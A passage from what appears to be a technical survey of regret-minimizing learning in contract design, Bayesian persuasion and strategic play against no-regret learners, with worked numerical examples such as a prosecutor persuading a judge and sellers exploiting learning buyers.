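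When Bacchiocchi and colleagues published this rate, it was better than the general one for three or more outcomes. Ai and colleagues have since improved the general rate, so the exponent is now better only for five or more. The bound also contains a factor of m^n, where m is the number of outcomes and n is the number of actions. With ten outcomes and three actions, this factor is 1,000, so the bound is below T only after at least 10^15 rounds.

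**Diminishing returns.** *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) assumes that more effort makes better outcomes more likely, but by less and less. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, report its regret as order T^(20/21), with an exponent that does not grow with the number of outcomes. The general rate is now lower than T^(20/21) when there are fewer than 20 outcomes. Zhu and colleagues point out that their hard examples violate the assumption that more effort makes better outcomes more likely, so the T^(20/21) result does not contradict the lower bound either.

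Poiani and colleagues study agents who can only work or shirk. The principal knows the outcome probabilities and base costs of both actions, but not the agent's type, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the cost of effort.

A contract then affects behaviour only through the gap between the expected payment for working and the expected payment for shirking. Agents work if this gap covers their cost of effort. The principal can compute the cheapest contract that produces any given gap, so it only has to learn which gap to offer, however many outcomes there are.

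Poiani and colleagues space the grid of gaps so that each step raises the expected payment by the same amount. Spacing the gaps evenly would not work, because a slightly larger gap can be expensive when the two actions lead to similar outcomes. For example, if working succeeds with probability 0.80 and shirking with 0.75, increasing the gap by 0.01 means paying an extra 0.2 for each success, or 0.16 on average when the agent works. With a grid of about T^(1/3) steps, regret is of order T^(2/3) for any sequence of types. No algorithm can improve on this rate, even if the types are random draws from a distribution with a density.

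If every agent has the same hidden type, the principal can find it by binary search. To test a type, the principal offers the cheapest contract under which that type would work and checks whether the outcomes look like working or shirking. Let d be the difference between the two sets of outcome probabilities. A test takes about 1/d² rounds and loses at most an amount of order d in each, or about 1/d in total. With d = 0.01, a test takes about 10,000 rounds and loses about 100. If d is below 1/√T, testing would take too long, but the principal can pay nothing and lose only about √T over the T rounds. Regret is therefore of order √T up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound.

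After about log T tests, the principal commits to a contract, again moving the payments slightly towards the outcomes' values, because even a tiny error in the estimated type could make the agent shirk in every remaining round.

Poiani and colleagues mention two results with stronger feedback. If the principal learned its expected profit from each contract, rather than seeing one random outcome, regret for linear contracts would be only of order log log T. If it learned the agent's type after each round, regret for bounded contracts would be of order √(mT). Much of the difficulty of learning a contract therefore comes from the limited information in a single outcome.

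### Paying a language model by results

Customers of AI companies often pay per token, a small unit of text. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) argue that this gives an AI agent a reason to produce more text than a task needs or to use a cheaper model than it should. They study a contract that instead pays the agent a share of the value of its correct answers. The agent secretly chooses one of two language models and how many tokens to use.

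They first measured how accuracy grows with the number of tokens on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters levelled off at 50% correct, and one with 3 billion at 82%. They set the larger model's cost per token at four times that of the smaller one. In theory, the agent should then switch to the larger model at a share of 0.37.

The principal's profit jumps at this point, as it did when the worker started to work. According to the fitted formulas, the principal keeps the equivalent of about 45 percentage points of accuracy at a share of 0.37, but at most 37 points while the agent uses the smaller model. The best contract therefore pays just enough to make the agent switch.

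In the experiment, the agent first learned how to respond to different shares during 2,000 episodes, and it switched models at a share of 0.41. The researchers then froze its behaviour and let a principal learn for 3,000 episodes, each with 16 random questions. The principal chose among 21 shares, using the same kind of rule as Zhu and colleagues' algorithm for linear contracts. The principal's final share was close to the theoretical optimum, and a second pair of models gave similar results.

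In the experiment, a simple algorithm found a good share in a few thousand episodes, or about 140 per share on average. But Sreenivas and Larson report the final choice rather than regret, so it is unclear how much the principal lost while learning. The agent could not react to the principal's experiments, and its learning method already used the form of the theoretical payoff, which made agreement with the theory more likely. The models were small, the questions had answers that the principal could check for free, and the researchers chose most of the token costs so that a switch would occur. When a much stronger language model made the agent's decisions instead, its choice of model was broadly consistent with the theory, but its choice of token budget was not.

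## Bayesian persuasion over repeated rounds

In Bayesian persuasion, a sender influences a receiver by controlling what she learns before she acts, rather than by paying for results as an employer does. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the model in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, and *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) works through a numerical version of this example.

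The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and both the prosecutor (the sender) and the judge (the receiver) know this prior. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The model assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Before he learns whether the defendant is guilty, he commits to a signalling scheme, a public rule for what he will say in each state of the world.

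If he says nothing, the judge always acquits. If he always tells the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He does better by recommending conviction whenever the defendant is guilty and also, with probability 3/7, when the defendant is innocent. He then recommends conviction with probability

0.3 + 0.7 · 3/7 = 0.6.

Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge's belief after the recommendation is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and she convicts. No scheme can achieve a higher conviction rate. The judge's belief, averaged over signals, must equal the prior of 0.3. She convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, so the probability of conviction is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

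The judge gains nothing from this, because she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone.

A recommendation is persuasive if the receiver does best by following it, and the sender's payoff drops discontinuously when it stops being persuasive. If the prosecutor recommends convicting innocent defendants with probability 0.42 instead of 3/7, he still gets a conviction 59.4% of the time. If he raises the probability to 0.44, the judge's belief falls to 0.493 and she never convicts. A sender who doesn't know the prior or the receiver's preferences therefore risks losing his whole payoff by recommending his preferred action slightly too often.

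In the repeated version, nature draws a new state in each round, and the sender competes with the best fixed scheme. How fast the sender can learn depends on what it doesn't know. Leaving out constants, and also logarithms where the rate is a power of T, the best guarantees discussed below are:

| What the sender does not know | What it learns from | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's type, which an adversary picks from a known list | types or actions | √T |
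| The prior, which receivers don't know either | states | √T |
| The prior, which receivers know | actions | log T, or log log T with two actions |
| The belief of a strategic receiver who returns every round | actions | (log T)² |
| The prior and the receiver's preferences | states and actions | √T |
| The receiver's other sources of information | states and actions | T^(3/4) |
| How strongly the receiver reacts to evidence | actions | log log T |

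All these results assume that the receiver knows the current scheme, whereas *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who have to infer it from past rounds.

### Receivers of unknown type

Castiglioni and colleagues let an adversary choose the receiver's type in each round. The sender knows the prior, the possible types and what each type wants, but not which type it faces.

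Suppose some judges are strict and convict only at a belief of 0.75 or higher. The prosecutor's original scheme leads to a belief of 0 or 0.5, so lenient judges convict 60% of the time and strict ones never do. Under a more informative scheme, which leads to a belief of 0 or 0.75, both types convict 40% of the time. The original scheme produces more convictions on average if fewer than a third of the judges are strict.

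There are infinitely many other schemes, but the prosecutor can ignore nearly all of them. At any belief between 0.5 and 0.75, the lenient judge convicts and the strict one acquits. A signal that leads to a belief of 0.6 therefore has no advantage over a suitable mixture of signals that lead to 0.5 and 0.75. The same argument applies to every other belief except the thresholds 0.5 and 0.75, where one type of judge changes its action, and the endpoints 0 and 1. The average belief must be 0.3, and some best scheme always uses just two of these four beliefs, one below the average and one above. That leaves three schemes, which pair 0 with 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

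With more states, the beliefs that matter are the corners of the regions where no type changes its action. For d states, n types and m actions, the list contains at most about (nm² + d)^d schemes. If the sender learns the receiver's type after each round, it can calculate what every scheme on the list would have earned and use Hedge, which gives regret of order √(T·d·log(nm² + d)).

If the sender sees only the receiver's action, it must estimate the payoffs of the schemes it did not use. Castiglioni and colleagues' algorithm does this in a few randomly placed test rounds, as in bilateral trade. The sender doesn't need to test every scheme, because their payoffs all depend on how often each receiver type appears. For example, only lenient judges convict at a belief of 0.6, so a signal that leads to that belief reveals the share of strict judges.

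However, the sender cannot produce every belief as often as it likes. The prosecutor can make a judge certain of guilt in at most 30% of rounds, and for rarer states the limit is lower. Dividing by such small probabilities makes the estimates very noisy. The algorithm avoids these beliefs, which introduces some bias. Its regret is of order T^(4/5), or about 63,000 over a million rounds if we ignore the other factors.

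*Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is optimal. The paper describes each scheme only by the sender's expected payoff against each type. In the example, the three schemes become the points (0.6, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3), where the first number is the payoff against a lenient judge and the second is the payoff against a strict one. In each round the adversary decides which of the two numbers the sender receives. The sender's expected payoff is then linear in the chosen point, and good algorithms already existed for linear problems with bandit feedback. If such an algorithm recommends a point between the schemes, such as (0.5, 0.2), the sender chooses at random between schemes that average to it. The number of dimensions equals the number of types, however many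 states and signals there are.

*Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) applies this representation to a sender who plays a series of games. The sender starts each game from what worked in earlier ones, which lowers its average regret per game when the games are similar.

### Too many recommendations to compute

The algorithms above need few rounds but a lot of computing time. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round can guarantee sublinear regret, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Even when the sender knows that all types are equally likely, finding a nearly optimal scheme is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from having both many states and many types. If the number of states is fixed, the list of schemes has polynomial size.

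A single signal has to work for every type at once, so it amounts to a list of recommended actions, one for each type, such as "convict if you are lenient, acquit if you are strict". With 20 types and two actions, there are about a million such signals.

Bernasconi and colleagues avoid this by letting the receiver report her type. The sender offers a menu with one scheme per type, the receiver picks a scheme, and the sender sends a signal according to it. With 20 types, the menu needs only 20 schemes with two signals each.

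The receiver must have a reason to pick the scheme intended for her. Suppose the prosecutor offers his original scheme to lenient judges and the more informative one to strict judges. A lenient judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time under the first and 90% under the second, so she will claim to be strict. The sender therefore considers only menus where no type gains by misreporting. With a few extra variables, a polynomial number of linear inequalities describes all these menus, so the sender can search them efficiently.

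The receiver's choice also reveals her type, which gives the sender full feedback. With n types and T rounds, regret is at most √(nT), or about 4,500 for 20 types and a million rounds. The benchmark is now the best fixed menu, which is at least as good as the best fixed scheme because a menu can offer the same scheme to every type.

### Several receivers

A sender who can speak privately to several receivers must also decide how to coordinate the signals. Suppose each of two judges convicts if her belief that the defendant is guilty is at least 0.5, and each hears only her own recommendation. If a conviction needs both votes, the prosecutor should always send both judges the same recommendation, and he succeeds 60% of the time. If one vote is enough, he should still recommend conviction to both when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, he should recommend conviction to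 at most one judge, choosing each with probability 3/7. A judge who is told to convict still has a belief of 0.5, but the prosecutor now succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 · 6/7 = 0.9.

*Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) studies receivers who each say yes or no and whose payoffs do not depend on what the others do. Each receiver has a small, fixed number of possible types, and the sender learns all the types after each round. What an efficient algorithm can achieve depends on how the sender's payoff grows with the number of receivers who say yes.

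If the payoff has diminishing returns (is submodular), as when one vote is enough, an efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed scheme earns, minus a term that becomes negligible per round. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, even in a single round with known types.

If each additional yes is worth more than the last (a supermodular payoff), or if only the number of yeses counts, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimal payoff. These are the easier cases when the sender knows the receivers' types, so the difficulty comes from having to find one scheme for many combinations of types (59,049 for ten receivers with three possible types each).

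Type reporting helps here too. The sender first offers each receiver a separate menu, so it chooses only 30 schemes for the ten receivers. It decides how to coordinate their signals after they report their types. Bernasconi and colleagues obtain regret of order √T in polynomial time for both kinds of payoff, provided an extra yes never hurts the sender. Without type reporting, they also obtain regret of order √T when the sender sees only actions, but the algorithm may be slow and the sender must know in advance which combinations of types can occur.

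### A prior that nobody knows

When a video platform recommends a new channel, neither the platform nor its users know yet how often the channel's videos are good. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*. The sender, here the platform, knows what receivers want and observes the state in every round, so it can estimate the prior from how often each state has occurred.

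Using the best scheme for the current estimate is risky. If the true probability of guilt is 0.3 but the prosecutor's estimate is 0.31, he recommends convicting innocent defendants with probability 0.449. The correct belief after a recommendation is then 0.488, which is too low for a conviction.

Receivers who don't know the prior may not notice such an error straight away. Zu and colleagues still require that, with high probability, the recommendations are persuasive in every round. They argue that a platform has a reputation to protect, and that users may be able to check afterwards whether its advice was good. The requirement also ensures that the advice is mostly in the receivers' interest while the sender is still learning. A sender could meet the requirement by always recommending what is best for the receiver, but the prosecutor would then get a conviction only 30% of the time and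 lose 0.3 per round against the benchmark.

The algorithm keeps a set of priors consistent with the states seen so far, and chooses the best scheme that is persuasive for all of them. If the prosecutor knows only that the prior probability of guilt is between 0.29 and 0.31, he acts as if it were 0.29 and recommends convicting innocent defendants with probability 0.408. If the true prior is 0.3, he gets a conviction 58.6% of the time, instead of the 60% he would get if he knew the prior.

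The loss of 0.014 is proportional to the uncertainty about the prior. Zu and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the loss grows at most linearly with this uncertainty for any number of states and actions. After t rounds the uncertainty is about 1/√t, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the losses over T rounds add up to order √(T log T). The sender can compute each scheme efficiently.

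No algorithm can reduce regret below order √T, even if the sender may break the persuasiveness requirement much more often. Over T rounds, the sender cannot reliably distinguish priors that differ by less than about 1/√T. In the lower-bound example, staying persuasive under all of these priors adds regret of order 1/√T in every round.

### A prior that receivers know

Regret is much lower if the receivers already know the prior, because the sender can then learn it from their actions. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) gives the example of a dating platform that is new to a city, where local users know more than it does about how good a match is likely to be.

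Suppose the prosecutor recommends convicting innocent defendants with probability x. A judge who knows the prior p follows the recommendation only if p/(1−p) is at least x, so one decision by the judge shows whether this ratio is at least x. The prosecutor can find the prior by binary search on x, without observing whether defendants were guilty.

Li and Lin extend this search to any finite number of states and actions, with regret of order log T. After the search, the sender makes its recommendations slightly more informative so that they remain persuasive despite the small remaining error. If the receiver has only two actions, regret falls to order log log T. The sender increases x in coarse steps, then finer ones, as a seller would raise a price when all customers have the same valuation.

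Both rates are optimal. They do not contradict the √T lower bound of Zu and colleagues, because receivers in that setting do not know the prior and so cannot reveal it. Li and Lin's bounds also apply to a fixed instance as T grows, and their constant may be large for difficult instances.

A receiver who returns every round may pretend to be hard to persuade so that the sender gives her more information later. In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin (2025) consider such a receiver. They also allow her belief to be wrong, so the sender cannot learn it from how often each state occurred in the past.

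Their algorithm again uses binary search, but it waits a fixed number of rounds after each answer before using it to change the scheme. If the receiver's discount factor is 0.9, a benefit 100 rounds away is worth less than 0.003% of the same benefit today. She will therefore give a misleading answer only when the two actions are almost equally good for her, which causes only a small error in the estimate. The search needs about log T answers and waits on the order of log T rounds after each, so regret is of order (log T)².

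The same rate holds against a stronger benchmark, in which the sender knows the receiver's belief and can punish her in later rounds for ignoring a recommendation. As with strategic buyers, regret is linear if the receiver doesn't discount the future at all.

### Neither the prior nor the receiver's preferences

*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the sender knows neither the prior nor the receiver's preferences, but sees the state and the receiver's action in each round.

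Without the prior, the sender cannot calculate the receiver's belief after a signal. Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore describe a signal by its "slice", which lists the probability that the sender uses it in each state. The prosecutor recommends conviction with probability 1 if the defendant is guilty and 3/7 if innocent, so this signal's slice is (1, 3/7). Halving both probabilities would not change the receiver's action, so the algorithm rescales each slice to add up to 1, which turns this one into (0.7, 0.3). The judge convicts if the first number is at least 0.7 and acquits otherwise.

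The sender can find this boundary without knowing the judge's prior or preferences. An even-handed judge with a prior of 0.3 has her boundary at 0.7, and so does a judge with a prior of 0.5 who requires a belief of 0.7. Both respond the same way to every signal. Estimating the prior and the preferences separately would introduce small errors into the boundary, and even a tiny error could lose the conviction.

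The algorithm has three phases:

1. It observes states for about √T rounds to get a rough estimate of the prior. It then excludes slices that would lead to a signal in fewer than about one in √T rounds, since testing them would take too long.
2. It tests the remaining slices. For each test, it commits to a scheme with two signals, one of which has the slice in question, and waits until that signal occurs. By searching between slices that lead to different actions, it locates the boundaries of the receiver's choices, much as a principal can map the contracts that lead to each action.
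3. It combines the boundaries with an estimate of the prior, which it updates in every round, to compute the scheme with the highest estimated payoff.

The second phase can locate the boundaries exactly because all probabilities and utilities are assumed to be fractions of limited length. Each test takes up to about √T rounds. The number of tests depends on the numbers of states and actions but only weakly on T, so the search adds regret of order √T. The excluded signals and the errors in the prior add about the same amount.

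Regret of order √T is the best possible. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct two instances with slightly different priors in which the receiver's actions don't reveal which is the true one. The sender can tell them apart only by counting how often each state occurs, which is as slow as estimating the bias of a coin. Li and Lin's faster rates require the sender to know the receiver's preferences.

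The regret bound also includes a factor equal to the number of ways to choose d items from d + n, where d is the number of states and n the number of actions. This factor is 6 for the prosecutor and judge but 184,756 for ten states and ten actions, which is enough by itself to keep the bound above T for the first 34 billion rounds. A second lower bound shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable, because the best scheme may require one particular belief out of exponentially many candidates.

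### Receivers with other sources of information

Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a receiver who chooses between two actions after getting signals from both the sender and an outside source, much as a customer may read independent reviews as well as the seller's description. The sender knows the prior, both sides' preferences and the number of possible outside signals. It sees the state and the receiver's action, but never the outside signal.

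Suppose the judge also hears a witness, who incriminates 80% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones. Incriminating testimony doubles the odds of guilt, so the judge convicts if the prosecutor's signal alone would put the probability of guilt at 1/3 or more. Testimony that doesn't incriminate divides the odds by three, so she convicts only if that probability is at least 3/4.

A prosecutor who doesn't know about the witness and aims to bring the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5 gets a conviction 36% of the time. The best scheme aims for a belief of 1/3 and gets a conviction 48% of the time. It gives the judge less information than the original scheme and relies on the witness to raise that belief to 0.5.

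The prosecutor can learn all this by varying the belief his signal would produce on its own and watching how often the judge convicts. As this belief rises past 1/3, the conviction rate jumps from 0 to 80% for guilty defendants and from 0 to 40% for innocent ones. At 0.75, both rates jump to 100%. The position of each jump shows how the judge reacts to one kind of testimony, and its size shows how often that testimony occurs.

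With more states, the outside signals divide the set of possible beliefs into many regions. Ten signals can produce as many as 1,024 regions if there are enough states, but only ten boundaries separate them. Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm chooses a random line that, with high probability, crosses the relevant boundaries at well-separated points. It finds the jumps along this line by repeated binary search, then commits to a scheme that allows for the remaining errors.

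Regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The rate is higher than √T because the algorithm stops learning after the search, and because it must estimate conviction rates at beliefs where some states are very rare. The bound grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and outside signals, but with three equally likely states and three outside signals it is still about 650,000 over a million rounds, even if we ignore constants and logarithms and assume the receiver's choice matters equally in every state.

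The result also assumes that no region is too thin and that the receiver is never indifferent between her actions when she knows the state. The search takes a polynomial number of rounds, but computing the final scheme takes exponential time.

### Receivers who update too little

People often give too little weight to new evidence, especially when it comes from an algorithm. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. One merchant may treat a warning as strong evidence, while another hardly changes her mind.

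In their model, the receiver's belief after a signal is

(1 − α)·(prior) + α·(correct belief),

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that the sender doesn't know. If the judge has α = 0.5, a signal that should raise her belief from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it only to 0.4, and she acquits. The prosecutor needs a signal that should raise it to 0.7, and he can send one at most 0.3/0.7 = 43% of the time. If α is below 2/7, she acquits even when the evidence is conclusive.

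A binary search for α has regret of order log T. Pan and colleagues reduce this to order log log T by searching from the safe side, as in posted pricing. The prosecutor starts with nearly conclusive evidence and gradually weakens it, taking finer steps after each refusal to convict. No algorithm can achieve regret of a lower order.

The same rate holds for any finite number of states and actions, though the constant depends on the instance. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. The rate is so low partly because the sender knows everything except one number and the form of the bias.

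### One chance to persuade

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) uses "regret" for a problem with one round and no learning. The sender wants a yes from a receiver whose preferences it doesn't know. Regret is the probability of a yes under the best scheme for that receiver, minus the probability under the scheme the sender chose. The sender picks the scheme with the smallest worst-case regret.

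If the sender knows how the receiver ranks the states, for example that she always prefers higher quality, it can keep regret to at most 1/e, or about 0.37, however many states there are. Without this knowledge, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of states grows, so no scheme gives a useful guarantee.

If a prosecutor doesn't know what belief in guilt the judge requires to convict, his smallest possible worst-case regret is exactly 1/e. The scheme that achieves this gives the judge a belief of 0 with probability 0.37, and otherwise a random belief between 0.3 and about 0.82. A judge who requires a belief of 0.5 then convicts only 23% of the time, compared with 60% under the scheme designed for her. If the prosecutor faced the same judge repeatedly, he could find her threshold by searching down from beliefs high enough to convince her, and his average loss would go to zero.

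## When the other side is also learning

In the models above, the people on the other side either did what was best for them or their actions formed an arbitrary sequence. The patient buyers who refused good prices to get better ones later did the most to work out what was best. But an advertiser rarely knows how a search engine sets its reserve prices, and a new employee rarely knows exactly what the boss rewards. They have to learn by trial and error, and may well use a no-regret algorithm.

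Suppose one party, the leader, knows that the other is learning and plans around it. A natural benchmark for the leader's payoff is the Stackelberg value, the most the leader could earn by announcing a fixed strategy to someone who then responds optimally. This is the revenue from the best posted price for a seller, the profit from the best fixed contract for a principal, and the payoff from the best signalling scheme for a sender.

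Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild conditions the leader can always get nearly this much from a no-regret learner. The leader plays the same strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly best for the learner, who eventually finds it. Whether the leader can get more depends on how the learner uses past rounds.

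### Luring a buyer with free items

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls an algorithm mean-based if it rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best. Formally, over T rounds, if action i's total payoff trails action j's by more than γT, the algorithm chooses i with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as T grows. Standard versions of Hedge and Exp3 are mean-based. With 100 actions and a million rounds, Hedge's learning rate is about 0.0021, and an action that trails the best by 10,000 has less than a billionth of its weight.

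In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds on average, and in the other half it is equally likely to be worth 1/2 or 1. The buyer knows its value before each round and runs a separate copy of Exp3 for each value. The best posted price earns the seller 1/4 per round. The seller instead gives the item away in the first half of the rounds and charges 1 in the second half. In each round, the buyer only chooses whether to take the item.

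| Buyer's value | Payoff from buying, first half | Payoff from buying, second half | Total from buying returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | after 2T/3 rounds |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | after T rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

When its value is 1/4, the buyer keeps paying 1 until its losses cancel its gains from the free items, because until then buying has earned more in total than not buying. When its value is 1/2, it keeps buying through the last round. The seller therefore sells in every round between T/2 and 2T/3 and in half the rounds after that, for a total revenue of T/6 + T/6 = T/3. Over a million rounds, this is about 333,000, compared with 250,000 from the best posted price.

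The buyer has almost no regret. At values of 1/4 and 1/2, its total payoff is about zero, and it would not have earned more by always buying or never buying.

The seller can collect nearly the buyer's whole average value of 1/2 per round by offering more options, with free and expensive periods at different times. The same schedule works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers.

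Such an auction works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can run ordinary first-price auctions and lower the reserve over time, for example from 1/2 to 1/4 after a third of the rounds. When the item is worth 1 to the buyer, a bid of 1/2 earns 1/2 per round from the start. A bid of 1/4 earns 3/4 per round, but only after the reserve falls, so its total catches up only in the last round. The buyer therefore keeps paying 1/2 even after a bid of 1/4 would win. Revenue is 7T/24 over T rounds, or about 292,000 over a million rounds.

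### What swap regret adds

A learner can protect itself in many games by keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret compares the learner with every rule f that replaces each action a by some action f(a) wherever it occurs:

Swap regret = max over f of Σₜ uₜ(f(aₜ)) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

Ordinary regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one. Deng and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which the leader chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's:

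| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader could earn more only by playing Bottom more than half the time while the learner played Right, but a learner who expected this would choose Middle.

Against a mean-based learner, the leader plays Top in the first half and Bottom in the second. The learner starts with Left, but after the switch Left's small lead in total payoff disappears within about T/200 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but it would have lost 1 per round in the first half, so its total stays negative until the end of the game. The leader earns 2 in almost every round of the second half, which averages to about 1 per round over the whole game.

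The learner's ordinary regret is low, but its swap regret is about T/2, because Middle would have earned 1 in nearly every round in which the learner chose Right. A learner with low swap regret would have detected this, since it evaluates Right only on the rounds in which it plays Right.

The general proof uses the same idea, averaging the leader's play over all the rounds in which the learner chose some action b. If swap regret is low, either b is nearly a best response to that average or the learner rarely chose it. The leader could have announced this average strategy and received b in response, so it earns at most about the Stackelberg value in these rounds. The same holds for every action the learner uses, and therefore for the whole game.

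With only two actions, low ordinary regret is enough, because the gain from swapping the actions is the gain from always playing one plus the gain from always playing the other. The buyer who kept paying 1 also had only two options, but it had private information about its value. In such games, a learner needs to have low regret under a stronger form of swap regret that accounts for this information.

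Hartline describes how to build a low-swap-regret algorithm from copies of Hedge, one for each action. Each copy learns the best replacement for its own action. In every round, the algorithm chooses probabilities that stay the same after these replacements are applied. Suppose the copy for A replaces it with B with probability 0.2, and the copy for B replaces it with A with probability 0.1. The algorithm then plays A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, so that equal amounts of probability move in each direction. The swap regret is at most 2√(TK ln K) for K actions and T rounds. For 100 actions and a million rounds, this is about 43,000, ten times Hedge's bound for ordinary regret.

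This protection can be slow to take effect. Suppose the Stackelberg value is 0 and the learner loses only 0.01 by choosing an action that gives the leader 1. A learner with an average swap regret of 0.005 can still choose this action half the time, giving the leader 0.5 per round.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary to protect the learner in every game. If an algorithm can end up with swap regret R, there is a game in which a leader gains R/2 more than the Stackelberg value allows. A leader who faces several learners at once can lose this advantage. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the leader earns less than the Stackelberg value.

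### Bidding algorithms that sellers cannot exploit

At a value of 1/2, the buyer in the free-item auction would have gained by bidding as it did at a value of 1/4 and stopping after 2T/3 rounds. Braverman and colleagues therefore add options of the form "bid as I would at this lower value" to each copy of the algorithm. If the buyer has no regret about any of these options, its purchases and payments satisfy the same conditions as in a truthful auction. The seller can then earn no more on average than from the best posted price.

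This protection greatly increases regret when values are continuous. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) calculate regret of order T^(7/8), or about 178,000 over a million rounds. They also point out that nearly all earlier algorithms with regret of order √T in first-price auctions, including those of Han and colleagues, are mean-based and therefore exploitable.

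Their alternative is online gradient ascent. The bidder draws its values independently from one distribution and sees the highest rival bid or the reserve after each auction. The algorithm describes a bidding rule by the share of values at which the bidder bids at least 0.01, at least 0.02, and so on. After each auction, it moves these shares a small step in the direction that would have increased the bidder's expected profit.

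For a fixed number of possible bids, the algorithm's regret is of order √T even against adversarial rivals. The seller's total revenue exceeds that of the best posted price by at most order √T. A version of the algorithm that does not require the distribution of values as input also gives advertisers almost no reason to misreport their values to it.

The protection depends on how the algorithm keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose the buyer with value 1/4 in the free-item auction adjusts its probability of buying by 0.001 times the payoff from buying. After 500,000 free rounds, the adjustments add up to 125. A "lazy" version, which is mean-based, stores the 125 but buys with probability 1, so it keeps buying at the high price for another 165,000 rounds before the probability starts to fall. An "agile" version, which is not mean-based, resets the total to 1 whenever it exceeds 1, so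 it stops buying after about 1,300 rounds at the high price.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, show that gradient ascent is not the only simple algorithm that works. Suppose there is one positive bid b, equal to the reserve, and the bidder makes it when its value is in the top share p of the distribution. Let v be the lowest value at which it bids. Raising p slightly adds purchases of items worth v at a price of b, so the slope of the bidder's expected profit is v − b. The seller's revenue is

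bp = vp − p(v − b).

The first term, vp, is what the seller would earn by posting a price of v, so it cannot exceed the revenue of the best posted price. If values are uniform, b = 0.6 and p = 0.6, then v is 0.4 and the seller earns 0.36, more than the 0.25 from the best posted price. The second term accounts for 0.12 of the seller's revenue. It equals what the bidder would gain by never making the positive bid, if the bidder's profit kept changing at its current rate as p fell to zero.

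The sum of these gains over all rounds is the bidder's "linearized regret" against always bidding zero. If this regret grows sublinearly in the number of rounds, the seller's average revenue cannot stay above that of the best posted price. Low ordinary regret does not guarantee this. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the bidder does better than every fixed bidding rule, yet the seller still earns a constant amount more per round than the best posted price would bring in.

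Any algorithm with low regret on linear problems can therefore protect the bidder, provided it learns from these slopes. With K possible bids, Hedge limits both the regret and the seller's extra revenue to order √(T log K), compared with √(TK) for gradient ascent. Sellers can exploit Hedge when the bidder runs a separate copy for each value, but not when a single copy decides what share of values goes with each bid. A bidder that does not know the distribution of its values can estimate it from past values, erring on the low side, and still achieve the same rate up to logarithmic factors.

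Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, independently proves a similar result for several bidders. The auctioneer may change the format every round, as long as raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning and bidding zero costs nothing. If every bidder uses the method, average revenue exceeds that of the best one-shot auction by an amount that goes to zero. These results cover only auctions, so they don't contradict the general need for low swap regret.

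### Contracts that pay well and then stop

An employer can exploit a mean-based worker in much the same way. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a success is worth 1 to the employer. A worker who does nothing never succeeds. Moderate effort costs the worker 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and high effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The employer can offer the worker 1/3 of the value of a success to get moderate effort, or 2/3 to get high effort, and earns 1/3 per round on average either way.

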